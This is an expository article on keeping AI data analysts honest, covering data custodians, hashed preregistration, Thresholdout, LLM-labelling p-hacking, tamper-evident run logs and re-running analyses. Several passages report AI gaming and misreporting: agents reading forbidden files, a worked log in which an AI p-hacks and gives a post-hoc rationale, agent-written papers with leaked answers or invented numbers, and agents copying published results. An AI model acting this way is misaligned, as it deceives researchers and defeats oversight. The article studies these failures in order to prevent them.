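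The correction replaces the usual normal distribution with one cut off at the reporting threshold, and then finds the range of true effects compatible with the estimate. The size of the correction depends heavily on how close the result is to the threshold. Suppose the researcher would have reported an analysis only if it favoured the drug by at least 1.96 standard errors. After the correction, an estimate of 4.0 stays at about 4.0, 3.0 falls to 2.7, 2.5 falls to 1.5, and 2.1 falls to −2.7. The last figure means that a result just above the threshold carries almost no information when readers would never have seen one that fell short. It is not evidence that the drug does harm.

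Sarfati and Vilfort apply the method to a study of sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The researchers had planned to estimate separate effects for naps and for each of two night-time sleep treatments. When neither night-time treatment showed an effect alone, they pooled the two to gain precision. Under three plausible versions of the deviation set, the correction ranges from zero to large enough to matter economically.

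The method depends on researchers honestly describing what they would have done with different results, which they may not know. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest default thresholds, such as 5% significance, for cases where the true threshold is unclear. They also show that a researcher who can describe only the part of the deviation set close to the actual data still gets a valid, though wider, interval.

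Deciding whether a deviation was unrelated to the results can be hard. In a study of government purchasing offices, the researchers added an analysis after discussing the experiment's effects with participants. Sarfati and Vilfort treat this change as needing no correction. But Olken warns that hearing impressions from participants who know their treatment can have the same effect as looking at the data. On his view, this deviation counts as one prompted by the results, and an auditor would be right to ask what the participants had told the researchers.

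Researchers can estimate an AI analyst's deviation set instead of guessing it. They can restart the AI on simulated data with stronger, weaker and absent effects, and count how often it departs from the plan in each case. If it pools the two sleep treatments equally often regardless of their effects, the ordinary confidence interval holds. If it pools them only when neither works alone, the researchers can use the simulations to estimate the threshold needed for the correction.

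## Locking the plan before the AI sees the data

A registry's date stamp shows when somebody filed a plan, but not what they had already looked at. An AI analyst is fast enough to analyse the data and write the plan on the same day. Even an AI analyst acting in good faith may see the outcomes before it writes the plan. If it finds the data file in the same folder as its instructions, it may open the file to check the column names and print a summary of the outcomes along the way.

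The AI may also have met published results in training, before the researcher had even opened the registry.

A lock therefore has to cover access to the data as well as the document. Drug trials have worked this way for decades.

### How trials keep the results out of sight

A double-blind trial hides treatment assignments from both patients and staff. Under the FDA's E9 guideline, treatments arrive in packs labelled only with a patient number and a treatment period. The sponsor or an independent party securely files the randomisation schedule, the list that links numbers to treatments. E9 also keeps some details of the schedule out of the protocol, because staff could use them to work out who is getting the drug. For example, if staff know that every block of four patients contains two on the drug, and side effects reveal the first three patients' treatments, they can work out the fourth.

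After the last patient's last visit, staff clean the data by chasing missing forms and querying impossible values. They do this blind, because someone who knew the groups might query bad results more eagerly in one group than in the other. Data managers then lock the database so nobody can edit it. In the same period, the statisticians complete their blind review and settle the analysis plan. If the review leads to a change in a principal feature of the analysis, the sponsor must amend the protocol, while smaller changes go into the plan. The randomization schedule is opened only after all these steps. Under E9, redefining the primary outcome after that point is almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is so hard to assess.

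Long trials need early looks at the results, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once the drug has clearly been shown to save lives. But each look is another chance of a false positive. If a trial of a useless drug tests its results at five evenly spaced looks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten looks it is about 19%. E9 therefore calls for every look to be planned in the protocol, with rules that control the overall error rate. One standard rule for five looks lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.016 for each look.

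The people who run the trial should not see these interim results. E9 recommends that many trials, especially those of major public health importance, have an independent data monitoring committee review them. The committee, which includes statisticians and other scientists, advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Usually a statistician from outside the trial team prepares the unblinded tables. The investigators learn only the decision, and the committee keeps its minutes and the interim results for inspection after the trial. The University of Warwick's *Statistical Considerations* (2026), a British trials unit's procedure, describes oversight as commonly split between a monitoring committee and a steering committee, both external to the trial team.

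Later guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which also produced E9, deal mostly with leaks of unblinded information. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), from ACRO, a trade association of companies that run trials for others, collects the relevant passages. Under one, everyone involved should document who may see unblinded information and how. According to another, routine monitoring of unblinded data can leak information even in a trial with no planned interim analysis.

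Trials that change course partway through are harder to keep blind. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline known as E20, covers such trials, including those that might drop a dose after an interim analysis. According to EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the sponsor specifies the possible changes in advance. But if the low dose is dropped halfway through, everyone can still guess how it was doing. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a trade summary, therefore recommends keeping investigators from learning of such changes as far as possible, and using confidentiality agreements and firewalls around the interim data.

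### The same steps for an AI analyst

Each of these steps has a counterpart when an AI does the analysis.

| In a trial | For an AI analyst |
|---|---|
| Blinding | A custodian keeps the real data where the AI cannot reach them |
| Blind review | The AI writes and tests its code on shuffled or simulated data |
| Database lock | The custodian freezes the data file and records its fingerprint |
| Final plan before unblinding | The researchers register the plan, the code and their fingerprints |
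| Unblinding | The custodian runs the code once on the real data |
| Monitoring committee | Someone outside the team sees any early results and passes on only a decision |

The custodian could be a data archive, a trials unit, a contract statistician or, in a small laboratory, a colleague with no stake in the result. The AI must have no technical means of reading the data. Telling it not to open a file is not enough, given how often some agents cheated in Gray Swan's tests. The custodian also has to account for copies, such as last month's export in a shared folder or a slide showing interim results.

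For a trial, it is usually best to write the analysis code on shuffled data. The custodian randomly reassigns the treatment labels and leaves everything else unchanged. The AI then sees the real missing visits and oddities, much as statisticians do in a blind review, but any difference between the groups is due to chance.

Other columns can still reveal which treatment a patient received. Suppose 60% of patients on a drug and 10% on placebo report a dry mouth. An AI that ignored the shuffled labels and guessed "drug" for everyone with a dry mouth would guess correctly for about 75% of patients. If dry mouth has no bearing on the outcome, comparing the two guessed groups would show a little over half of the drug's true effect. E9 recognises the same risk with human staff and suggests withholding certain laboratory results from them. A custodian should withhold side effects, drug levels and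 anything else that follows from the treatment until the final run.

Observational studies are harder to plan this way, because nobody assigned treatment at random. Shuffling the outcome column hides the results but also removes the outcome's links with age, income and every other variable, so the AI cannot check whether its model fits. Simulated data have the same weakness unless somebody builds those links in. With a large dataset, the custodian can instead release a random tenth of the real records for the AI to develop the plan on, and leave that tenth out of the final analysis.

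The final run will sometimes crash because real data contain problems that nobody anticipated. The custodian should then check that the error message contains no patient data and return it without any results. The AI reproduces the error in the practice data and fixes the code, and the researchers register the new version alongside the old one. Any change to the code after an estimate has appeared is a deviation from the registered plan.

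All this takes a second person's time and perhaps a few days. That seems worthwhile when somebody will act on the result, but excessive for a quick look at a survey.

Withholding the data until the plan is locked does not remove what a model learned about them in training. For an old public dataset, the best protection is to use a model that has no internet access and whose training ended before anyone published results from the data. There may be no such model for a well-known dataset, in which case the report should disclose that the model may have been trained on the results before it planned the analysis.

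### What a hash proves

The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it.

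A researcher can therefore put the hash of the analysis code in a public registry, and an auditor can recompute the hash from the code a year later. If the two hashes match, the code existed by the registry's date and hasn't changed since.

The hash can match even if the researcher wrote the plan after seeing the data, for example by trying 90 specifications and hashing the one that worked best. A researcher could also register the hashes of twenty plans and later reveal only the one that worked. Registries offer some protection against this. AsPredicted, a preregistration website, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. Researchers should still register the readable plan with the hash, because readers looking for rival plans cannot interpret hashes alone.

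| What an auditor wants to know | What can show it |
|---|---|
| Is this the code that the researchers registered? | The hash of the code |
| Did the code exist before the final run? | The registry's date |
| Did the code run on the agreed data? | The hash of the data file, with the custodian's record of the run |
| Had the AI seen the outcomes? | The custodian's access records; for public data, nothing conclusive |
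| Did the researchers register other plans? | A search of public registries |

An unchanged script can also give different results if it draws random numbers, depends on a software package that has since changed, or sends text to an AI model that its provider has updated. The researchers should fix the random seed and hash the whole software environment. If the script needs a live AI model, the hash does not cover the model's part of the analysis.

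### Data that analysts must query many times

Running the code once suits a trial with one main question, but not a hospital database that dozens of AI analysts will query for years. Analysts usually split such records at random into a training set, which they explore freely, and a holdout set for checking what they find. The first check is sound, but they base later questions on earlier answers, and after enough checks they have fitted their findings to the holdout set too.

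Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label set by a simulated coin toss, so no rule could truly predict the label more than 50% of the time. Their analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule appeared to be right over 63% of the time in the holdout set.

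The 63% comes from many small chance correlations added together. Each correlation had to be at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets and in the same direction, which happens by chance about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes pass. Each of these leans towards the right label in the holdout set by only about 0.015 standard deviations.

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is a reusable holdout. Their main version is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers questions about the holdout set so that analysts never see it. A query can be any average between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients that a prediction rule classifies correctly. The custodian chooses a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

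1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It calculates the average in the training set and in the holdout set.
3. It compares the gap between them with *T* plus some random noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst already knew that number and learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus a little noise, deducts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

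The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak. Its scale is 2*σ* for the threshold, 4*σ* for each comparison and *σ* for the answer.

In the next table, an AI analyst tests five rules for predicting which patients will return to hospital. The custodian has set *T* to 4 percentage points, *σ* to 0.2 points and the budget to 2. The analyst sees only the training accuracy, the answer and the remaining budget.

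| Rule | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Gap (points) | Threshold plus noise (points) | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 70% | 1 | 4.3 | 71% | 2 |
| B | 78% | 69% | 9 | 3.8 | 69.3% | 1 |
| C | 74% | 72% | 2 | 3.5 | 74% | 1 |
| D | 83% | 70% | 13 | 4.6 | 69.8% | 0 |
| E | 76% | 75% | not calculated | not calculated | None | 0 |

The algorithm showed that rules B and D fit chance patterns in the training set. Rule E was sound, but the analyst had used up the budget by then.

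Without the noise, an analyst could work out the holdout average by asking a series of nearly identical questions and finding the exact point where the answer changes. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. If no single record can noticeably change an answer, an analyst who relies on the answers cannot fit a finding closely to the holdout records.

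The custodian picks a tolerance *τ*, a small failure probability *β* and a maximum number of queries *m*, then sets *T* = 3*τ*/4 and *σ* = *τ*/(96 ln(4*m*/*β*)). If the holdout set is a large enough random sample, then with probability at least 1 − *β* every answer is within *τ* of the true population value. This holds until the analyst has made *B* queries whose training average is wrong by more than *τ*/2. The number of queries the holdout set can support grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows no faster than about the square of that size.

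The formula requires about 17 million holdout records for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% failure probability. If the analyst had fixed all 1,000 questions in advance, about 530 records would be enough. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the formula's settings for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings with 10,000 records. These stopped the overfitting and still let the analyst find real patterns when the data contained some, but they came without a proof.

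Thresholdout is therefore of little use to a trial with 440 patients, but it could suit a national database of health records. Better software is unlikely to remove the need to limit the number of queries. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately answer more than roughly *n*² freely chosen queries on *n* records if each query may depend on earlier answers.

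*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a simpler option, in which the custodian answers only yes or no. Suppose an analyst can ask up to 100 times whether a finding passes a test in the holdout set, and the custodian stops after two yeses. There are at most 5,051 possible sequences of answers, so the answers can steer the analyst's choice of a hundredth question in at most 5,051 ways. If a useless finding would normally pass the test one time in a million, its chance of passing is now at most 5,051 in a million, or about 1 in 200. The test has to be very strict to keep the chance this low.

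The query budget matters more with AI analysts because one could use it up within seconds. Ten sessions with separate budgets could together reveal ten times as much, so the custodian should count all queries to the dataset, across users and sessions.

### When an AI model does the measuring

In some studies an AI model produces the data. For example, it might read 10,000 newspaper articles and label each one as friendly or hostile to immigration, and a researcher might then use the labels in a regression. If the plan locks only the regression, the researcher can still change the labels by rewording the prompt or switching models until the regression gives the wanted result. The published analysis will still match the plan.

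*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from social science datasets that already had trusted labels, mostly from people, and had 18 language models label the same texts with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if using the AI's labels instead of the trusted ones changed whether there was a significant difference, or changed its direction.

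| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the trusted labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the trusted labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three errors, because the first can occur only when there is no true difference and the other two only when there is one. Random labels would have scored 53%.

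All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably miss fewer real differences, but there is less reason to expect a large fall in false positives. The false-positive rate stayed between 26% and 33% across the 18 models, and the largest models were only somewhat better on average than the smallest. The rate fell from 33% to 27% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but it was 26% for both the smallest and the largest Llama models. High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, labels with an accuracy score of 93% still carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion, which can happen when a model's mistakes fall unevenly between the two groups being compared.

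The comparison is strict about small differences. If the trusted labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the AI's labels give 0.051, the conclusion counts as wrong although the evidence has hardly changed. Errors were most common near 0.05, but they remained frequent far from it. The researchers also made the test easier by dropping texts on which the human labellers disagreed.

These are the errors researchers make when they pick a model and prompt without looking at the result. A researcher who does look could try different combinations of model and prompt and find a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference. They could also hide 98% of the true differences and reverse 68% of them. Using only the seven best models, they could still find a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses with no true difference.

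Baumann and colleagues want researchers to preregister every combination they will use and report all the results. They also tested human labels as a safeguard. Analyzing only 100 human labels, with no AI labels, gave false positives about 10% of the time. Statistical corrections that combine a few human labels with many AI ones brought false positives down to the normal rate, but some raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

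### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistering a prompt and a model helps only if the researcher has not already tried them together. A custodian can withhold patient data, but nobody can withhold a commercial AI model and a pile of public newspaper articles. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah get round this by having researchers commit to a model that no one has used yet:

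1. The researchers settle the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. They register all of it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model, and the result is the study's confirmatory one.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name the model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and the share of unusable answers at which the researchers move on to the next model. It should also cover new families and withdrawn models. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

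Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions where there was no effect to find. The first was how many of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was assumed to be none. For the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. The model should pick the later day about half the time, but a researcher promoting a diet would want it to pick the later day more often.

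They ran 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, its framing, the randomness settings and the number of items per request, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration had "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model to be released:

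mitigation rate = (hacks that fail on the next model) ÷ (all hacks for which there is a next model)

| | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the study on March 25, 2026, after testing 14 models. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

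A researcher who deliberately registered the most hackable configuration would still have failed at least 60% of the time. When the team built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have prevented hacking, because four of the six later models could be hacked with at least one configuration.

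The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these hacks may have been luck. A fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Consistent with luck, 24% of all 184 usable diary results reached the 53% bar, as did 27% of those that followed a hack, so a hack on one model barely predicted the result on the next. Only 2 of the 184 reached 59%, the bar Thomas and colleagues give for conventional significance. The protocol protects against luck, which is much of what p-hacking exploits, but the diary task hardly tested whether it protects against a prompt that reliably misleads.

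The peer reviews tested this better. Of all their results, 12% were hacks, compared with 26% of those that followed a hack, so some prompts did carry over. Two of the configurations that gave the model ten reviews at a time produced hacks with three successive models, from Google and Anthropic. A determined researcher could try thousands of prompts instead of eleven and keep one that misleads every current model, which would have a better chance of misleading the next. A reviewer can at least inspect the registered prompt, and may notice an instruction to count doubtful cases as AI-written.

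Both tasks also had only two possible labels and 100 items each, so the rates may differ for harder measurements. The protocol cannot make the labels accurate. If the next model consistently mislabels sarcasm as praise, the researchers will reach a wrong conclusion even if they follow their plan. They still need to check the model against a sample of human labels fixed in the plan.

A model that does not exist yet is safest for labelling because nobody can have tuned a prompt to it. But an older model is safer for analysing a published dataset, since it is less likely to have the results in its training data. A study that needs both can use an older model to write the code and a future one to label the texts.

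## Recording and re-running the AI's analyses

Researchers can run analyses that appear in neither their registered plan nor their published report. With human statisticians, these were nearly impossible to discover, because someone could fit a model, dislike the answer, close the window and forget it within a week. An AI analyst works by sending commands to a computer, and the software that relays them can save every one.

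This run log is mainly useful for recovering *k*, the number of tests behind a reported p-value. Suppose the report gives p = 0.03 and the log contains twelve tests of the same hypothesis. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004, so the result is not significant after correction. That threshold is too strict if the twelve analyses reuse the same patients, but readers who know about the other eleven can at least look at them.

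### What to record

| Entry | What to save | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt word for word, including the system prompt and later replies from people | Whether anyone asked for a particular result |
| Model | Exact identifier, date and settings | Whether the registered model did the work |
| Scripts | Every version that ran, with its hash, including those that crashed | Where the code departed from the registered code |
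| Outputs | Every table, figure and error message | What the AI had seen before each choice |
| Specifications | One line per fitted model: outcome, patients, adjustments, estimate and p-value | How many results the AI could choose from |
| Reasons | A sentence for each choice, written before the next result appears | Whether the reason fits the order of events |
| Sources of numbers | The script and output file behind each number in the report | Whether the AI calculated the number or made it up |

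The log has to record how many models the AI fitted. One script can fit 500 models in a loop, so counting scripts or sessions would miss most of the models the AI tried.

Suppose the AI analyst in the depression trial leaves the following log, in which positive figures favour the drug.

| Step | What the AI did | Result | Reason it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the registered script | Crashed on a score of 63, on a scale that ends at 60 | None |
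| 2 | Treated that score as missing and ran the script again | 1.8 points, p = 0.07 | A score of 63 is impossible |
| 3 | Left out patients who changed their dose | 1.7 points, p = 0.09 | Dose changes may blur the effect |
| 4 | Left out hospital 4 | 2.3 points, p = 0.03 | Hospital 4 held its visits late |

The report presents step 4 as the main result, declares the exclusion and mentions the late visits. Anyone who compared it with the registration would find a declared deviation with a plausible reason. The log shows that the AI raised the late visits only after two analyses had missed significance, although it had the visit dates from the start. The AI also never asked the statistician who was supposed to approve deviations. The change in step 2 needed approval too, but it is much less worrying because the AI had not yet seen an estimate.

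The software around the AI should write the log where the AI cannot edit it. It can make deletions visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If somebody removed step 3, the hash in step 4 would no longer match the entry before it. The researchers could still rewrite everything from step 3 onwards, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to the custodian who holds the data.

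*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) describes a free tool that already does some of this, using record files and commands in the project folder. For each piece of work, the files record what the researcher asked for, what the AI chose, what somebody checked and who accepted the result. If an error surfaces later, a colleague can find the tables it affected, and the error stays marked as open until someone confirms that the correction worked throughout the project. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the tool on their own projects but have not yet tested whether it improves research. They also warn that such records may contain personal information. A printed error message can include a patient's details, so the full log of a trial may have to stay with the custodian.

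### A short record of decisions

Few editors will read a complete log. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may be unable to follow such logs, which would weaken oversight where the stakes are highest.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that, as they work, researchers keep a brief record of the decisions AI influenced, including the choice of what to study, so that others can check them. The usual journal disclosure statement shows that researchers used AI, but not which decisions it influenced.

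Current papers rarely contain this information. The UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental science papers that had used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

According to *Disclosure is not documentation*, a one-line disclosure is often enough when AI is used for spelling and grammar. When AI affects the substance of the work, the paper calls for a record of the task, the model, the type of input, the prompt or its category, what happened to the output and how a person verified it.

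The most useful record of a data analysis would probably have one line for each choice that could change the result. Each line would give the options considered, who chose, whether they had already seen results, and where the step appears in the log. The depression trial would need three lines, for the impossible score, the dose changes and hospital 4. If the AI wrote the record unaided, it could leave out the dose changes because that analysis never reached the report, so the logging software should supply the list of fitted models.

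### A platform that enforces the record

In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built record-keeping into Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans. Such records are useful in this field because researchers' methods vary widely. In a study published in 2020, seventy teams analysed the same brain-imaging dataset. No two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially.

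A planned analysis on the platform goes through these steps:

1. The researcher fills in a commitment card with the question, the analyses the AI may run, and the criteria for success and failure. The platform seals the card with a hash.
2. Before the AI runs a tool, a rule checker compares the request with the tool's requirements and records which ones it meets. For example, the two groups of subjects must be correctly aligned.
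3. The platform runs the tool in a fixed software version and saves the files.
4. A review layer fills in a claim card, which lists the checks that the claim passed and failed. It marks the claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. A difference that appears in only some of the permitted analyses counts as qualified, with its conditions attached.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from several companies on 60 tasks. The models chose a suitable tool on the first attempt 23.3% of the time without the platform and 93.6% with it. In a separate test of 50 questions, the share of claims with evidence that could be found and supported the claim rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Most of the remaining citations pointed to real sources that were off-topic or gave only partial support.

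Neither benchmark measures whether the finished analysis is correct. The models without the platform lacked its list of tools, its database of findings and its rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Even with the platform, nearly four in five claims lacked adequate support.

One error that the platform missed is more informative than the benchmarks. In a study of schizophrenia, the hypothesis was that patients and healthy people would differ in a particular direction. Because of a server fault, the platform passed the work to a general-purpose coding agent, which counted every p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction. As a result, nearly all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a person found it by reading the code and outputs. After the correction, half of the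 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

The team then added a check on direction and a warning whenever a general-purpose agent takes over. In a later test, the review layer accepted none of 16 invalid analyses. The team had assembled these cases after fixing the known fault, and with so few of them, the true rate of wrongly accepted analyses could still be as high as 19%.

The platform can also record a search and then freeze the result. In one project, it tried 116 ways of predicting cognitive ability from brain scans, and the best predictions had a correlation of 0.487 with the real scores. The researcher then froze a related method and tested it on ten new divisions of the same data. Its median correlation was 0.332, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of the published method. Some of the drop from 0.487 probably comes from picking the best of many attempts, although the method and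 the scoring also changed. All the data came from the same people, so the result still needs testing on others.

### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint about a much larger experiment in AI record-keeping. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the topics, computers and budgets, and the agents were supposed to do the rest. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them.

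Some of the agents audited the studies by recalculating headline findings from the saved files, and reproduced every one they tested. A ledger like this should catch the invented results that Bertran's team saw in its pilot runs, because no saved file would support an invented number.

A number can come from a real file and still be misleading. Agents once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself. In another case, an AI editor read the code of three papers submitted to a journal that the agents had founded. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in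 its own study and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

The journal's AI referees did much worse when they read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones.

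Results can also be misinterpreted even when the record of the analyses is perfect. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. A decision rule with fixed wording, such as "benefit not shown", would prevent that mistake.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. The evidence for this is weak. Two Gemini models scored the papers from their text alone, and all 21 text-only AI judges tested in the experiment failed a simple check with scrambled words. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

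### What a log cannot show

A log misses any work done outside logged sessions. A researcher could try ninety specifications on a laptop, then open a logged session and ask the AI to run the best one, and the log would show only that analysis. To prevent this, the data's custodian has to make logged sessions the only way to access the data. No such control exists for public data, so an auditor can only ask for bills and usage records from the accounts that the researcher discloses.

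The reasons an AI analyst gives in a log are also less reliable than the rest of the log, because the AI generates them as text and they may not match what drove its choices. In the immigration reanalysis, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search, yet it still favoured its chosen analysis when the result was significant.

An auditor can test a stated reason by restarting the AI just before the choice. In the depression trial, the auditor would restart it before step 4 twenty times with the log unchanged, where p = 0.07, and twenty times with the earlier results altered to p = 0.01. If late visits were the real reason, the AI should leave out hospital 4 about equally often in both sets. If it leaves the hospital out 15 times when p is 0.07 and twice when p is 0.01, the p-value affected the choice. The test needs the original model, so the auditor must run it before the company withdraws that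 model.

### Reporting the whole multiverse

A locked plan gives one result with a known error rate, but that result may depend on an arbitrary choice. The depression trial, for example, fixed one way of handling missing scores when another was equally reasonable. A multiverse analysis shows whether such choices matter. With two ways of handling missing scores, two statistical models, three sets of adjustments and two definitions of the week-8 visit, the trial has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. The locked specification still determines the trial's conclusion. If it shows a benefit but 21 of the other 23 do not, readers should know that the finding is fragile.

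The overall share of favourable results can hide the most important pattern. In the schizophrenia study, one hypothesis was that patients differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain systems than in those within them. Chen and colleagues ran 480 specifications, which gave 24 comparisons for this hypothesis, and 12 supported it. All 12 used ordinary or rank correlation, the two simpler measures of connection, and none used partial correlation or mutual information. Reporting only that half the comparisons supported the hypothesis would leave out that the result depends entirely on how researchers measure a connection.

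Researchers can also choose the list of specifications to get a particular result. Each of the four measures contributed six comparisons. If the researchers had added two more measures that behaved like ordinary correlation, the share of comparisons supporting the hypothesis would have risen from 50% to 67% (24 of 36) without any new evidence. In this study the collaborators had stated their hypotheses in advance, but the team had not sealed the list of specifications on a commitment card.

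To fix the list beforehand, the researchers can take these steps:

1. **Start from the locked analysis.** List only the choices for which a statistician could defend more than one option. Someone with no stake in the result should add to the list and strike out near-duplicates.
2. **Keep to one question.** Analyses with and without the effect of rescue medication have different estimands, so they belong in separate multiverses.
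3. **Let code build every combination.** If some combinations make no sense, name them and say why before seeing results.
4. **Choose the summary.** This could be the median estimate, with a breakdown for each choice.
5. **Test the code on shuffled data, then register it.** The report must include every specification, even those that crashed.

In a randomised trial, shuffling the treatment labels gives a valid test of all 24 specifications together, even though they are not independent tests. The analyst reassigns the labels at random, following the trial's randomisation scheme, runs all 24 specifications and records the median estimate. After doing this 999 times, the analyst counts how many shuffled medians favour the drug at least as strongly as the real one. If 31 do, the one-sided p-value is (31 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.032. This takes about 24,000 model fits, which a computer can do quickly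 if the models are simple.

### Having another AI repeat the work

Repeating an analysis can mean several things, and each version catches different errors.

| What the second analyst does | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the original code on the original data | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Mistakes in the code, selective reporting |
| Writes new code from the description of the methods | Code that differs from the description, vague methods | Selective reporting of an accurately described analysis |
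| Runs a registered multiverse on the same data | Results that depend on one choice | Biases that every specification shares |
| Follows a registered plan on new data | Chance findings and p-hacking | Biases that the new study repeats |

SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tests the simplest version of re-running an analysis. It contains 221 tasks from 54 papers. For nearly all of them, the original code had given the same answer each time the researchers ran it by hand. Claude Code, on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Codex often had trouble with missing software or with file paths from the original author's computer. Both models are now old, so current agents probably do better.

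The benchmark also includes ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the replication files. When the researchers added the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but results from another benchmark are consistent with this. On its social science tasks, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors, and 89% and 76% when they could not. Whoever re-runs an analysis should therefore not have access to the published results.

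In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues made the task harder by also withholding the original code. They took 48 social science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. One AI extracted the description of the methods and blanked out the numbers in the tables. Another received only that description, the empty tables and the data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them. The team therefore scanned the logs for forbidden files and searched the code for results that an agent had typed in rather than computed.

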